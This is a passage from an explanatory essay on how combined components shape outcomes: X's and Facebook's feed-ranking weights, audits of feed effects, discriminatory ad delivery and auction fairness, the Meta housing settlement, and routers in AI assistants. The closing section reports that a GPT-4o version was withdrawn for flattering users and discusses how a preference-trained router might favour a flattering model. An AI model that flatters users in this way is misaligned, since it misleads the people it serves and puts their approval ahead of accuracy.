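A second part of Phoenix estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in particular ways, such as liking it, replying to it, sharing it or reporting it. X's documentation of May 2026 lists 15 reactions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code X released that August, counts about 60 predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post. The ranker then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

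$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid\text{user, post}),$$

where $a$ is a reaction and $w_a$ is its weight. Reactions such as reports have negative weights.

Phoenix scores each post without reference to the others, so later rules have to keep the feed varied. If one author has several posts in the running, the ranker multiplies the score of the post in position $k$, counting from zero, by

$$0.25+0.75\times 0.5^{k}.$$

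An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score. Another step moves similar posts apart, and a separate rule can lift a little-known author's post to about 15th place. Finally, visibility rules drop posts labelled as spam or violence, and are stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow. According to JOPR, a typical request starts with a few thousand posts, from which the system selects 50 and shows up to 35.

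The prediction models' performance functions measure how accurately the models estimate likes and replies. Only the weights determine which matters more.

### A puppy and a complaint about cyclists

Two invented posts illustrate the effect of the weights. One is a photograph of a puppy, which many people like and few discuss. The other claims that cyclists should pay road tax, which fewer people like but many dispute. Twitter's published weights of April 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.

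| Reaction | Weight | Puppy: probability | Puppy: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| Score | | | 0.170 | | 0.361 |

The complaint scores much higher, even though users are five times as likely to like the puppy and 20 times as likely to report the complaint. Under the weights that X published in August 2026, likes and reposts count as before, but a reply counts 5 and a report −234. If all other predictions contribute equally to the two scores, the puppy now ranks higher, with 0.138 to the complaint's 0.133.

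Even if every probability in the table is exactly right, the two sets of weights produce opposite orders, and better predictions cannot determine how much a reply should count. Accuracy still matters when the scores are close. With the 2026 weights, a predicted reply rate of 3.1% instead of 3% would put the complaint back in front.

The 2026 code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If both posts came from authors with this mutual connection to the viewer, the complaint would outrank the other post by 0.583 to 0.198. An outsider who knew only the standard weights would therefore predict the wrong order for these users.

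### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced a change that used a similar formula. The company said it aimed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

The public learned Facebook's weights in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points based on the relationship between the people involved, so an exchange between friends could count for more than an exchange between strangers.

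This scheme does not distinguish a friendly conversation from a quarrel. Facebook's researchers reported internally that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that European political parties had complained of having to post more negative material to reach people. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. That estimate is weak evidence about the size of the effect, since parties have a reason to blame the platform for their own attacks. But it suggests that people who write posts adapt to the weights, which the formula does not take into account.

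According to the documents, Facebook also had a motive that it did not stress in public. Comments and other activity had fallen during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. In 2020, for posts on civic and health topics, the company removed the formula's prediction of how much interaction a post would generate as people reshared it. A manager wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other topics if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

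Facebook replied that its ranking change had not caused the world's divisions and that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades. A vice-president of engineering said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. Facebook had by then said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

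A later change to a single weight offers a clearer comparison. In October 2021 the *Washington Post* reported, also from internal documents, that Facebook had once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes and had cut its weight to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then received less misinformation and less disturbing content but were no less active on the site. Outsiders could not repeat the company's analysis, but it suggests that the harmful weight had added little engagement.

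### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code, including its ranking formula, on GitHub, a site for sharing software, in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Social Media Today, Twitter held back the training data and the models' learned parameters. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University that studies social media and politics, noted that key settings and lists of model inputs were also missing.

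Early readers misunderstood the weights, even though they could see most of the system. A widely shared summary stated that a like boosted a post by 30, a retweet by 20 and a reply by 1, which would make the puppy beat the complaint by a wide margin. But those numbers belonged to a search component, and the final ranker used different ones that favored replies over likes. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* traces the ranking weights and finds that they default to 0.0 in the main collection of code, with their real values stored elsewhere.

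Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that the data left out of the release mattered more than the code. Two models with different designs but the same training data generally behave more alike than two with the same design but different data, because a model learns patterns of user behaviour from its data. Other critics doubted the company's motives. In Fortune (2023), the technologist Anil Dash called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

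When X released a new version of its code in January 2026, Social Media Today noted that the company had not kept the 2023 code up to date. The new system relied on a model derived from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. X's documentation in May 2026 included the weighted-sum formula and a small trained model that anyone could run, but not the values of the weights.

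### What X published in August 2026

X filled many of these gaps on 13 August 2026, when it released the ranking weights, the training code, many of the filters and the labels that can limit a post's reach (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). European law already requires large platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, but a full table of weights gives much more detail than a general description.

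| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports the post has already received. People soon calculated, mistakenly, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a comment the next day to explain the mistake. They also wrote that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The report term therefore subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

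This correction also limits what the table can show about X's priorities. A large weight may mean that the company cares a great deal about a reaction or only that the reaction is rare. An outsider can't tell which without also knowing how often each reaction occurs.

X withheld other parts altogether. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the company did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could use them to avoid detection. X also did not publish its users' data or the live ranking model's learned parameters. Outsiders can train their own version on the artificial data that X supplied, but it won't have learned from real users' behavior. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that any political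 bias can now lie in what the model has learned instead of in readable code.

X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of labels that may have limited their posts' reach during the past month. Outside specialists had reviewed the code before publication. But neither measure shows that the public code matches what X runs, as several commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk had promised in July to invite third parties to check this. Even if the two match exactly, users may not all get the same feed, since some settings depend on which experimental group a user is in.

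If the code is genuine, an outsider can still conclude that X scores posts by the reactions it predicts, that it gives replies more weight than likes, and that none of the 15 reactions in its May documentation measures whether a post is true. The outsider cannot work out which kinds of post get high scores, because that depends on how users behave and on what the withheld model has learned from them.

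### Comparing the feed with what users want

Auditors can study the feed's output instead. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of about 800 Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company published its weights. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions its author expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because everyone rated both feeds, differences between users could not explain the results.

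Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. These two small differences in preference suggest that engagement is a reasonable guide to what people want from most posts but a poor one for political posts.

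Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility. But stated preferences are an imperfect replacement for the existing weights, because ranking by them also removed posts from the other political side, which could leave people in an echo chamber.

In the audit's data, Musk's account also appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, while the next most amplified account appeared only 144 more times. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because Musk had an enormous following and his posts drew many reactions, but no weight in the published formula explains the rest. The technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that month that Twitter's engineers had boosted his posts on his orders, which Musk denied. A special multiplier of that kind could override the formula, and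 an outsider who read only the weights would miss it.

At the other end of the list, Reuters appeared 518 fewer times in the ranked feeds and the *New York Times* 394 fewer. News organisations post many times a day, so they take up a lot of space in any feed that shows the newest posts first. Their lower counts in the ranked feeds therefore don't prove that Twitter penalised them.

A more recent study links the mismatch to replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts generally reflected users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify the available posts that conflicted with them. 404 Media quotes one of the researchers as saying that the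 meaningful misalignment appeared in replies, which people often write because they disagree. This fits the cyclist example, although the study is observational and did not vary the reply weight. A person may also want to read posts that conflict with their values, so a mismatch does not by itself show that the feed is serving them poorly.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested how feed ranking affects users by randomly assigning 4,965 active X users in the United States to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (Nature Asia, 2026). Those assigned to the ranked feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views.

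The researchers also found that the ranked feed contained more conservative and activist posts and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. This helps explain why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the change. Users had started following new accounts, whose posts also appeared in their chronological feeds, so earlier ranking had changed which posts the retrieval stage found later.

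Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no detectable change in political attitudes when users received a chronological feed for three months. These results may differ from those on X partly because the experiments switched the ranking off for people who already used it, which also had little effect on X.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing a weight directly in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. Their browser extension, which worked without X's cooperation, used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. After ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, users who received fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party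 on a 100-point scale, and those who received more felt about two points colder. The effect on each person was small, but the extension only reordered posts that X had already selected, and only for ten days.

None of the published weights is tied to a party or an ideology. The conservative shift might have come from differences in what users replied to, from the accounts that were most active in 2023, or from a rule that X had not published. The experiment measured the combined effect and cannot separate these causes, but it shows that a feed can have a consistent political effect that nobody could predict from its list of weights.

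### Are the weights the goal?

The sceptic's argument from the returns system applies well to a feed. The weighted sum is the ranker's objective for choosing posts, and its weights set how much each reaction counts. A political effect is then a by-product, like the refunds to angry customers. We can also use this view to predict correctly that if X raises the reply weight, posts that provoke replies will move up, unless one of the later rules prevents it.

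The difficulty is that companies change the weights and need some basis for doing so. According to its 2023 documentation, Twitter first set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them periodically to improve what it called platform metrics. Twitter did not name those metrics, which might have included how often people returned to the site, how long they stayed or how much advertising they saw.

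Suppose a company tests two reply weights on randomly chosen users. A month later, 60.0% of users assigned a weight of 13.5 are still using the site, compared with 60.5% of those assigned a weight of 5. A company that wants to retain users will choose 5, but so might a company that wants fewer quarrels, and their published code would be identical. The two companies would behave differently only after circumstances changed. For example, if quarrels began to bring users back, the first company would raise the weight and the second would leave it alone.

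X's reply weight fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in 2026, but the numbers don't show why. By 2026, X had completely changed the prediction model and added many more reactions to the formula. It may have lowered the weight to reduce arguments, or it may have rescaled the weights to suit the new model.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains why the reason matters by distinguishing direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In the paper's example, a developer called Mark has a recommendation model that maximises engagement and increases polarisation. His code would be the same whether or not he minded the polarisation. If he learns of it and does nothing, the system has achieved its assigned goal at society's expense. If he is dismayed, the system may not be serving his own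 goals either.

Facebook's documents suggest that there is not always a hidden measure behind the weights. The company used meaningful social interactions both to rank posts and to decide whether to accept other changes, so for a time the weighted sum was close to being the official goal. But the company had introduced the measure partly because activity was falling, and it later reduced some weights when its researchers found harm. The formula explained which posts people saw on a given day, while the concern about activity helps explain why Facebook chose those weights.

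The weights and the predictions are usually enough to explain to an outsider why one post ranked above another. To judge whether the feed serves its declared purpose, or to predict how it will change, the outsider also needs the company's test results and the measure it used to choose between them. X's 2026 release contains the settings that X chose, but those settings don't show which results led X to choose them.

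## Advertising delivery and skewed outcomes that no component asks for

X sets the weights that rank its posts, but which ad it shows also depends on what many other companies are willing to pay. An employer can ask a platform to show a job ad to both men and women, and most of the people who see it may still be men, although nobody at either company decided to leave women out.

### How an ad reaches a person

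*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on Facebook into two phases. In the creation phase, the advertiser supplies the text and image, sets a budget, and chooses an audience and an objective, such as getting as many views, clicks or sales as possible. In the delivery phase, Facebook holds an auction each time it has an ad slot to fill. Every ad whose audience includes the current user can compete, and Facebook usually bids on the advertisers' behalf.

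According to Facebook's documentation at the time, the ad with the highest "total value" won. This value combined the bid with two estimates made by Facebook, so the highest bid did not necessarily win.

| Part | Who sets it | What it is judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Text, image and audience | Advertiser | The responses the ad brings |
| Objective, bid and budget | Advertiser | The cost of each response |
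| Estimated action rate | Facebook | How well it predicts responses to the ad |
| Quality and relevance | Facebook | How well it predicts users' interest and their positive or negative feedback |
| Auction | Facebook | Total value of the winning ad |

None of these measures covers who sees the ad. In a hypothetical example, an employer bids $2 per click for a driving job. Facebook's models estimate a 1.2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1.0% chance that an equally qualified woman will. If the auction multiplies bid by probability and the quality scores are equal, showing the ad is worth 2.4 cents for the man and 2.0 cents for the woman. Suppose the best rival ad is worth 2.2 cents for both. The auction then always shows the job ad to the man and never to the woman.

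In practice the rival ads change between auctions, so the split would be less extreme. But because each auction has only one winner, a small difference between two predictions can become a much larger difference in who sees the ad.

### The Facebook experiment

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test whether delivery alone could skew an ad's audience. In each experiment on ad content, they ran the ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all of them faced the same competition from other advertisers.

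Facebook reported how many men and women each ad had reached, but not the recipients' race. To estimate race, the researchers took voter records from North Carolina, which list it, and uploaded an audience in which all the white voters came from one set of regions and all the Black voters from another. They could then infer recipients' race from Facebook's report on where people saw the ad. For the housing ads, they repeated each test with the regions swapped, in case people in some regions were more interested in certain kinds of property. They could not classify the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen regions.

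The researchers first varied only the budget, from $1 to $50 a day. Audiences were more than 55% male for ads with very low budgets and less than 45% male for ads with high budgets. This is probably because advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so a low-budget ad loses more of the auctions for women. An employer who sets a low budget can therefore reach fewer women without intending to.

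The content of the ad had a much larger effect. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female. Most of this difference came from the image. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

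This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the images itself instead of waiting to learn from users' clicks. To check, the researchers made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects and 44% male for those of stereotypically female subjects. Users could not have been responding to the pictures, so an automated image classifier was probably influencing delivery.

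Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 kinds of job, using five images for each. The lumber industry ads reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi company ads.

Housing ads showed little skew by sex but a clear one by race, with the Black share of the audience ranging from 51% to over 72%. The evidence of skew is this difference between ads that ran side by side. The target list held equal numbers of Black and white voters, but that doesn't make 51% the neutral result. A generic ad that linked to Google reached about the same audience as the housing ads at the 72% end, perhaps because more of the Black voters on the list used Facebook.

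The experiment shows that restricting advertisers' targeting options is not enough to prevent skewed delivery. Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Ali and colleagues point out that if this leads advertisers to choose broader audiences, Facebook's delivery system will have even more influence over who sees the ads. The experiment covered only the researchers' own ads, so it cannot show how job or housing ads are delivered in general, and it does not identify which features of an ad cause the skew.

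### Could qualifications explain the difference?

A platform could answer that more men than women are qualified to work as lumberjacks. US law lets employers prefer people who have the qualifications a job really requires, so an ad can reach a lopsided audience without being discriminatory.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this explanation by advertising pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but have different proportions of men and women. If qualifications alone determined delivery, both ads in a pair should have reached the same mix of people. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and Instacart, where more than half are women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller. The researchers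 ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences per platform.

Facebook's delivery differed significantly in all nine comparisons and followed the existing pattern of employment. For example, more men saw the Domino's ad, and more women saw the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a barely significant difference in the opposite direction to the one expected.

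The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it may appear. The researchers tested each pair with

$$Z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat s(1-\hat s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of women who saw the two ads, $\hat s$ is the share in both audiences combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the audiences. A value above 1.96 counts as significant. In one LinkedIn trial, women made up 54% of the Instacart audience and 49% of the Domino's audience, among the roughly 900 recipients whose sex the researchers could infer. This gives a $Z$ of about 1.6. With 1,400 recipients, the same five-point difference would have been significant. The software ads in the same set of trials differed by less than half a point, however, so LinkedIn's delivery may well have been close to even for some jobs.

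The gaps shrank when Imana and colleagues repeated the tests with a different advertising objective. They had first asked Facebook for "conversions", meaning people likely to act on the ad, and then for "reach", meaning as many people as possible. Even with reach, at least two of the three trials for each type of job showed a significant difference. Men and women may respond to an ad at different rates, so an employer who asks for conversions may be partly responsible for the skew, whereas asking only for reach gives Facebook no such reason to favour either sex.

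### Two fair advertisers and an unfair auction

The budget experiment suggests that competition alone can skew an audience. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that this can happen even if every advertiser behaves fairly.

They use a definition called individual fairness, which requires advertisers to treat similar people similarly. Let $D(u,v)$ measure how different two people $u$ and $v$ are for a particular task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest possible one. If an advertiser bids on them with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_v$, it is individually fair when

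$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v)$$

for every pair of people. What counts as similar depends on the task. Two equally qualified programmers are alike to an employer, but if only one of them has a baby, they are very different to a company that sells prams.

Suppose a job advertiser bids on every qualified person with probability 60%, and a baby-goods advertiser bids on new mothers with probability 80% and on nobody else. Each is fair on its own. When both bid on the same person, the baby-goods advertiser wins because it pays more. If the baby-goods advertiser bids with probability $p$ and the job advertiser with probability $p'$, a person sees the job ad with probability $(1-p)p'$. For a qualified new mother, this is $0.2\times0.6$, or 12%.

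| Qualified person | Baby-goods bid | Sees job ad | Sees job ad after employer bids more on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mother | 80% | 12% | 15% |
| Other woman | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Man | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| All women, if a quarter are new mothers | 20% | 48% | 60% |

The employer treats all these people identically, but the other women are five times as likely as the new mothers to see its ad. An auditor who checked each advertiser separately would find nothing wrong with either.

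The last column shows what happens if the employer notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its probability of bidding on them to 75%. Women as a group are now as likely as men to see the ad, so a comparison by sex would show no disparity. But new mothers have gained only three percentage points, and nearly all of the improvement has gone to women without babies. The employer is also no longer individually fair, because it bids differently on equally qualified men and women. Dwork and Ilvento warn that employers may be unable to detect the disparity affecting new mothers, since it can be illegal to collect data on parental status.

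Their theorem covers any rule for choosing between competing bids. It shows that for any two tasks, apart from some trivial cases, there are individually fair advertisers whose competition produces an unfair result. It does not establish how common these unfair results are.

They also propose a remedy in which the platform first picks one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser may bid. If the platform picks by coin toss in the example, every qualified person has a 30% chance of seeing the job ad. But this leaves many slots empty. A man sees one of the two ads 30% of the time instead of 60%, and baby-goods ads reach new mothers half as often. A platform that earns money from filled slots would have little reason to adopt this method voluntarily.

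Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, design an auction that loses less value. Its basic guarantee is that two people whom all advertisers value similarly will see similar ads. This would help the man and woman in the driving example if advertisers valued them similarly, but it would not protect the new mothers, because the baby-goods advertiser values them very differently from how it values everyone else.

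People may also disagree about whether the new mothers have lost anything. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) draws on envy-freeness, a standard that is met when no one would prefer what another person received. Under this standard, a new mother who is shown ads for prams has a complaint if she is looking for work, but not if she would rather see those ads.

### When fairness carries over to the whole

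Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components cannot establish whether a system is fair. Wang, Thain and colleagues at Google (2019) give a more encouraging answer for recommender systems in *Practical Compositional Fairness*. They accept that fair components do not guarantee a fair system, but ask how often they produce one in practice.

Their own counterexample is a bookshop that ranks books by multiplying the predicted probability of a click by the predicted rating a reader would give after clicking.

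| Prediction | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by each prediction alone puts one non-white author first and the other last, which Wang and colleagues count as equal exposure for the two groups. Ranking by the product of the predictions puts both white authors at the top.

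They then prove that fairness does carry over under certain conditions. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying scores becomes adding them. If each component gives both groups the same median score on this scale, and the scores and their sums are distributed symmetrically, the combined scores also have the same median for both groups. This works because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, and means can be added. The bookshop does not meet these conditions because both components score the non-white authors lower on average on the logarithmic scale, a difference that does not show in the separate rankings.

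In simulated data with two independent components, one group initially received 76% of the exposure. After the researchers adjusted each component so that both groups had the same distribution of scores, the first group's share fell to 48%. When the two components tended to disagree about members of the other group, the same adjustment reduced the first group's share only from 77% to 63%.

A simpler correction gave the groups the same average score and the same spread. In the second dataset, applying it to one component brought the favoured group's share down to 58%, but applying it to both left the share at 70%. Making a second component fairer therefore made the whole system less fair, much as a better disparity model made the car detector worse.

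Wang and colleagues also studied a large commercial recommender, comparing two groups of items. They measured how often it ranked an item that a user clicked above an item from the other group that the user did not click. It did so 59% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 74% when it came from the other. In a simulation, correcting only the click prediction reduced this gap from 15 percentage points to 9. No single correction was enough, but correcting all the components separately removed most of the unfairness.

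So component tests can be useful when one company controls every component and can check how their scores combine. The same remedy is harder to apply to an ad auction. For the job ad, the platform would have to make the baby-goods company bid equally on people with and without babies, which would defeat the point of its advertising. The study also measures fairness between groups, but the table of bids shows that equal treatment of men and women can hide unequal treatment of mothers.

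### What the auction's objective leaves out

As with a feed, the sceptic can treat the written objective, here showing the ad with the highest total value, as the goal and the skew as a by-product. But to predict who will see a given ad, an outsider would need every competing advertiser's bids as well as Facebook's predictions. Even the full release of Facebook's code and models would not include those bids, which other companies can change at any time. If a pram company ran out of money, the new mothers in the example could start seeing job ads the next day.

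### Correcting the audience in the Meta settlement

Regulators can avoid this difficulty by measuring the audience directly. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's advertising system, including the algorithms that determine who receives housing ads, discriminated against users in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the act, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options directly related to protected traits, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*.

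The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. The more important term required Meta to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's formerly Facebook target advertising system* (2023) explains that the system addresses differences between the audience an advertiser targets and the people to whom Meta's algorithms deliver the ad. If women are 50% of the eligible audience for an ad but only 38% of those who see it, the system has to reduce that variance of 12 percentage points.

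With this approach, nobody has to establish whether the image classifier, the click prediction or a rival's bid caused the difference. It also gives the whole system a measure that outsiders can check, which none of the parts had before. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity. Talk of the Sound's *US Attorney Reaches Settlement With Meta Platforms (Facebook) over Algorithmic Housing Discrimination* (2023), which carries the prosecutors' account, says that the system would cover all housing ads on Meta's platforms and that Meta had to meet the targets in stages, including one by the end of 2023. The agreement also provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

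The government concluded in January 2023 that the system would substantially reduce the differences. It made this forecast before the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, first reported on Meta's compliance figures in June 2023. A further report followed that October. Outside verification is a clear improvement on the earlier audits, in which researchers had to buy ads and infer people's race from their location.

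Even full compliance would leave some forms of discrimination undetected, because the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The Fair Housing Act also protects families with children, and the lawsuit had alleged discrimination on that ground too. If companies selling baby goods outbid landlords to reach new parents, a housing ad could miss those parents and still meet every target. The comparison also uses the eligible audience as its baseline, so the system would reproduce any imbalance in the audience the advertiser chose.

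Meta said it would eventually extend the system to job and credit ads, as Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reports.

### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European complaints have mostly been about job ads. *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 article from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the cases mainly through an interview with Berty Bannor. She is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights organisation that brought the complaint in the Netherlands.

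The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaign group, which took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook with neutral wording and images. According to Bannor, Facebook showed the ads for electricians and mechanics mostly to men and those for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results. Unlike the paired ads used by Imana and colleagues, this comparison does not separate the effect of sex from differences in qualifications.

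In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had used an advertising algorithm with a discriminatory effect and had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used sex, age, location, interests and other data to decide who would see which ads. The tests had also shown differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination, so a measured skew was not enough by itself to prove a violation.

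At the end of 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, likewise found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to fix the problem. Anadolu Ajansı's article, published well after that deadline, does not mention a fix.

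## AI assistants built from routers, retrievers and several models

The Justice Department could set targets for Meta's ad delivery because it is possible to count who sees an ad. Answers from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT are harder to measure. Users want correct, quick answers and the company also wants cheap ones, but a better answer often takes longer and costs more. In some assistants, a router makes part of this trade-off by choosing which language model answers each message.

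### The parts of an assistant

An assistant of this kind is a compound AI system. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for building one instead of relying on a single model. A search component can supply facts newer than the model's training data. Filters can control the output more tightly than training does. Developers can also spend more on some tasks than on others, whereas a single model has a fixed level of quality and cost.

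| Component | What it does | What engineers typically score | Effect on cost and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Picks a model for each message | Whether users prefer the answer, or whether it is correct | Decides how often the expensive model runs |
| Retriever | Fetches passages from the web or the user's files | How many relevant passages it finds | Each passage gives the model more to read |
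| Language model | Writes the answer and decides when to call tools | Correctness, users' preferences, compliance with content rules | Larger models and longer reasoning cost more |
| Tools | Run code, search or calculate | Whether each call returns the right result | Each call adds a delay |
| Safety filter | Blocks prohibited requests and answers | Harmful text caught, harmless text wrongly blocked | Adds a check to every message |

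The scores in the third column don't determine how to divide a limited budget. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to answer within 100 milliseconds, where the retriever could get 20 milliseconds and the language model 80, or the other way round. Somebody has to choose between these splits by looking at the final answers and deciding what counts as a good one.

Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, measured the trade-off in a small question-answering system. A classifier estimated each question's difficulty and sent it to either a cheap local model or an expensive commercial one. With a retriever added, the system scored 2.5 points lower than the commercial model alone and reportedly cost 27% less. That saving is doubtful because they give the same 27% for the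 system without the retriever and also report that retrieval raised the cost by 42%. If both figures use the same baseline, the full system would have cost slightly more than the commercial model.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI made a router central to ChatGPT in August 2025. Its stated purpose in *Introducing GPT-5* was a "unified system" that would respond quickly or think longer, depending on the question, and give expert-level answers.

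OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published with the launch, describes a router and two main models. A fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it replies, handled the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models handled the remaining questions.

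OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. It did not say how much each signal counted, and the word "including" leaves open whether it used others, such as cost.

These signals can conflict because people sometimes prefer answers that flatter them. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, its previous main model, for flattering users too much, and it trained the GPT-5 models to do this less. But if one GPT-5 model still flattered users more than the other, a router that learned mainly from users' preferences could come to favour that model, while a router that learned mainly from correctness would not.

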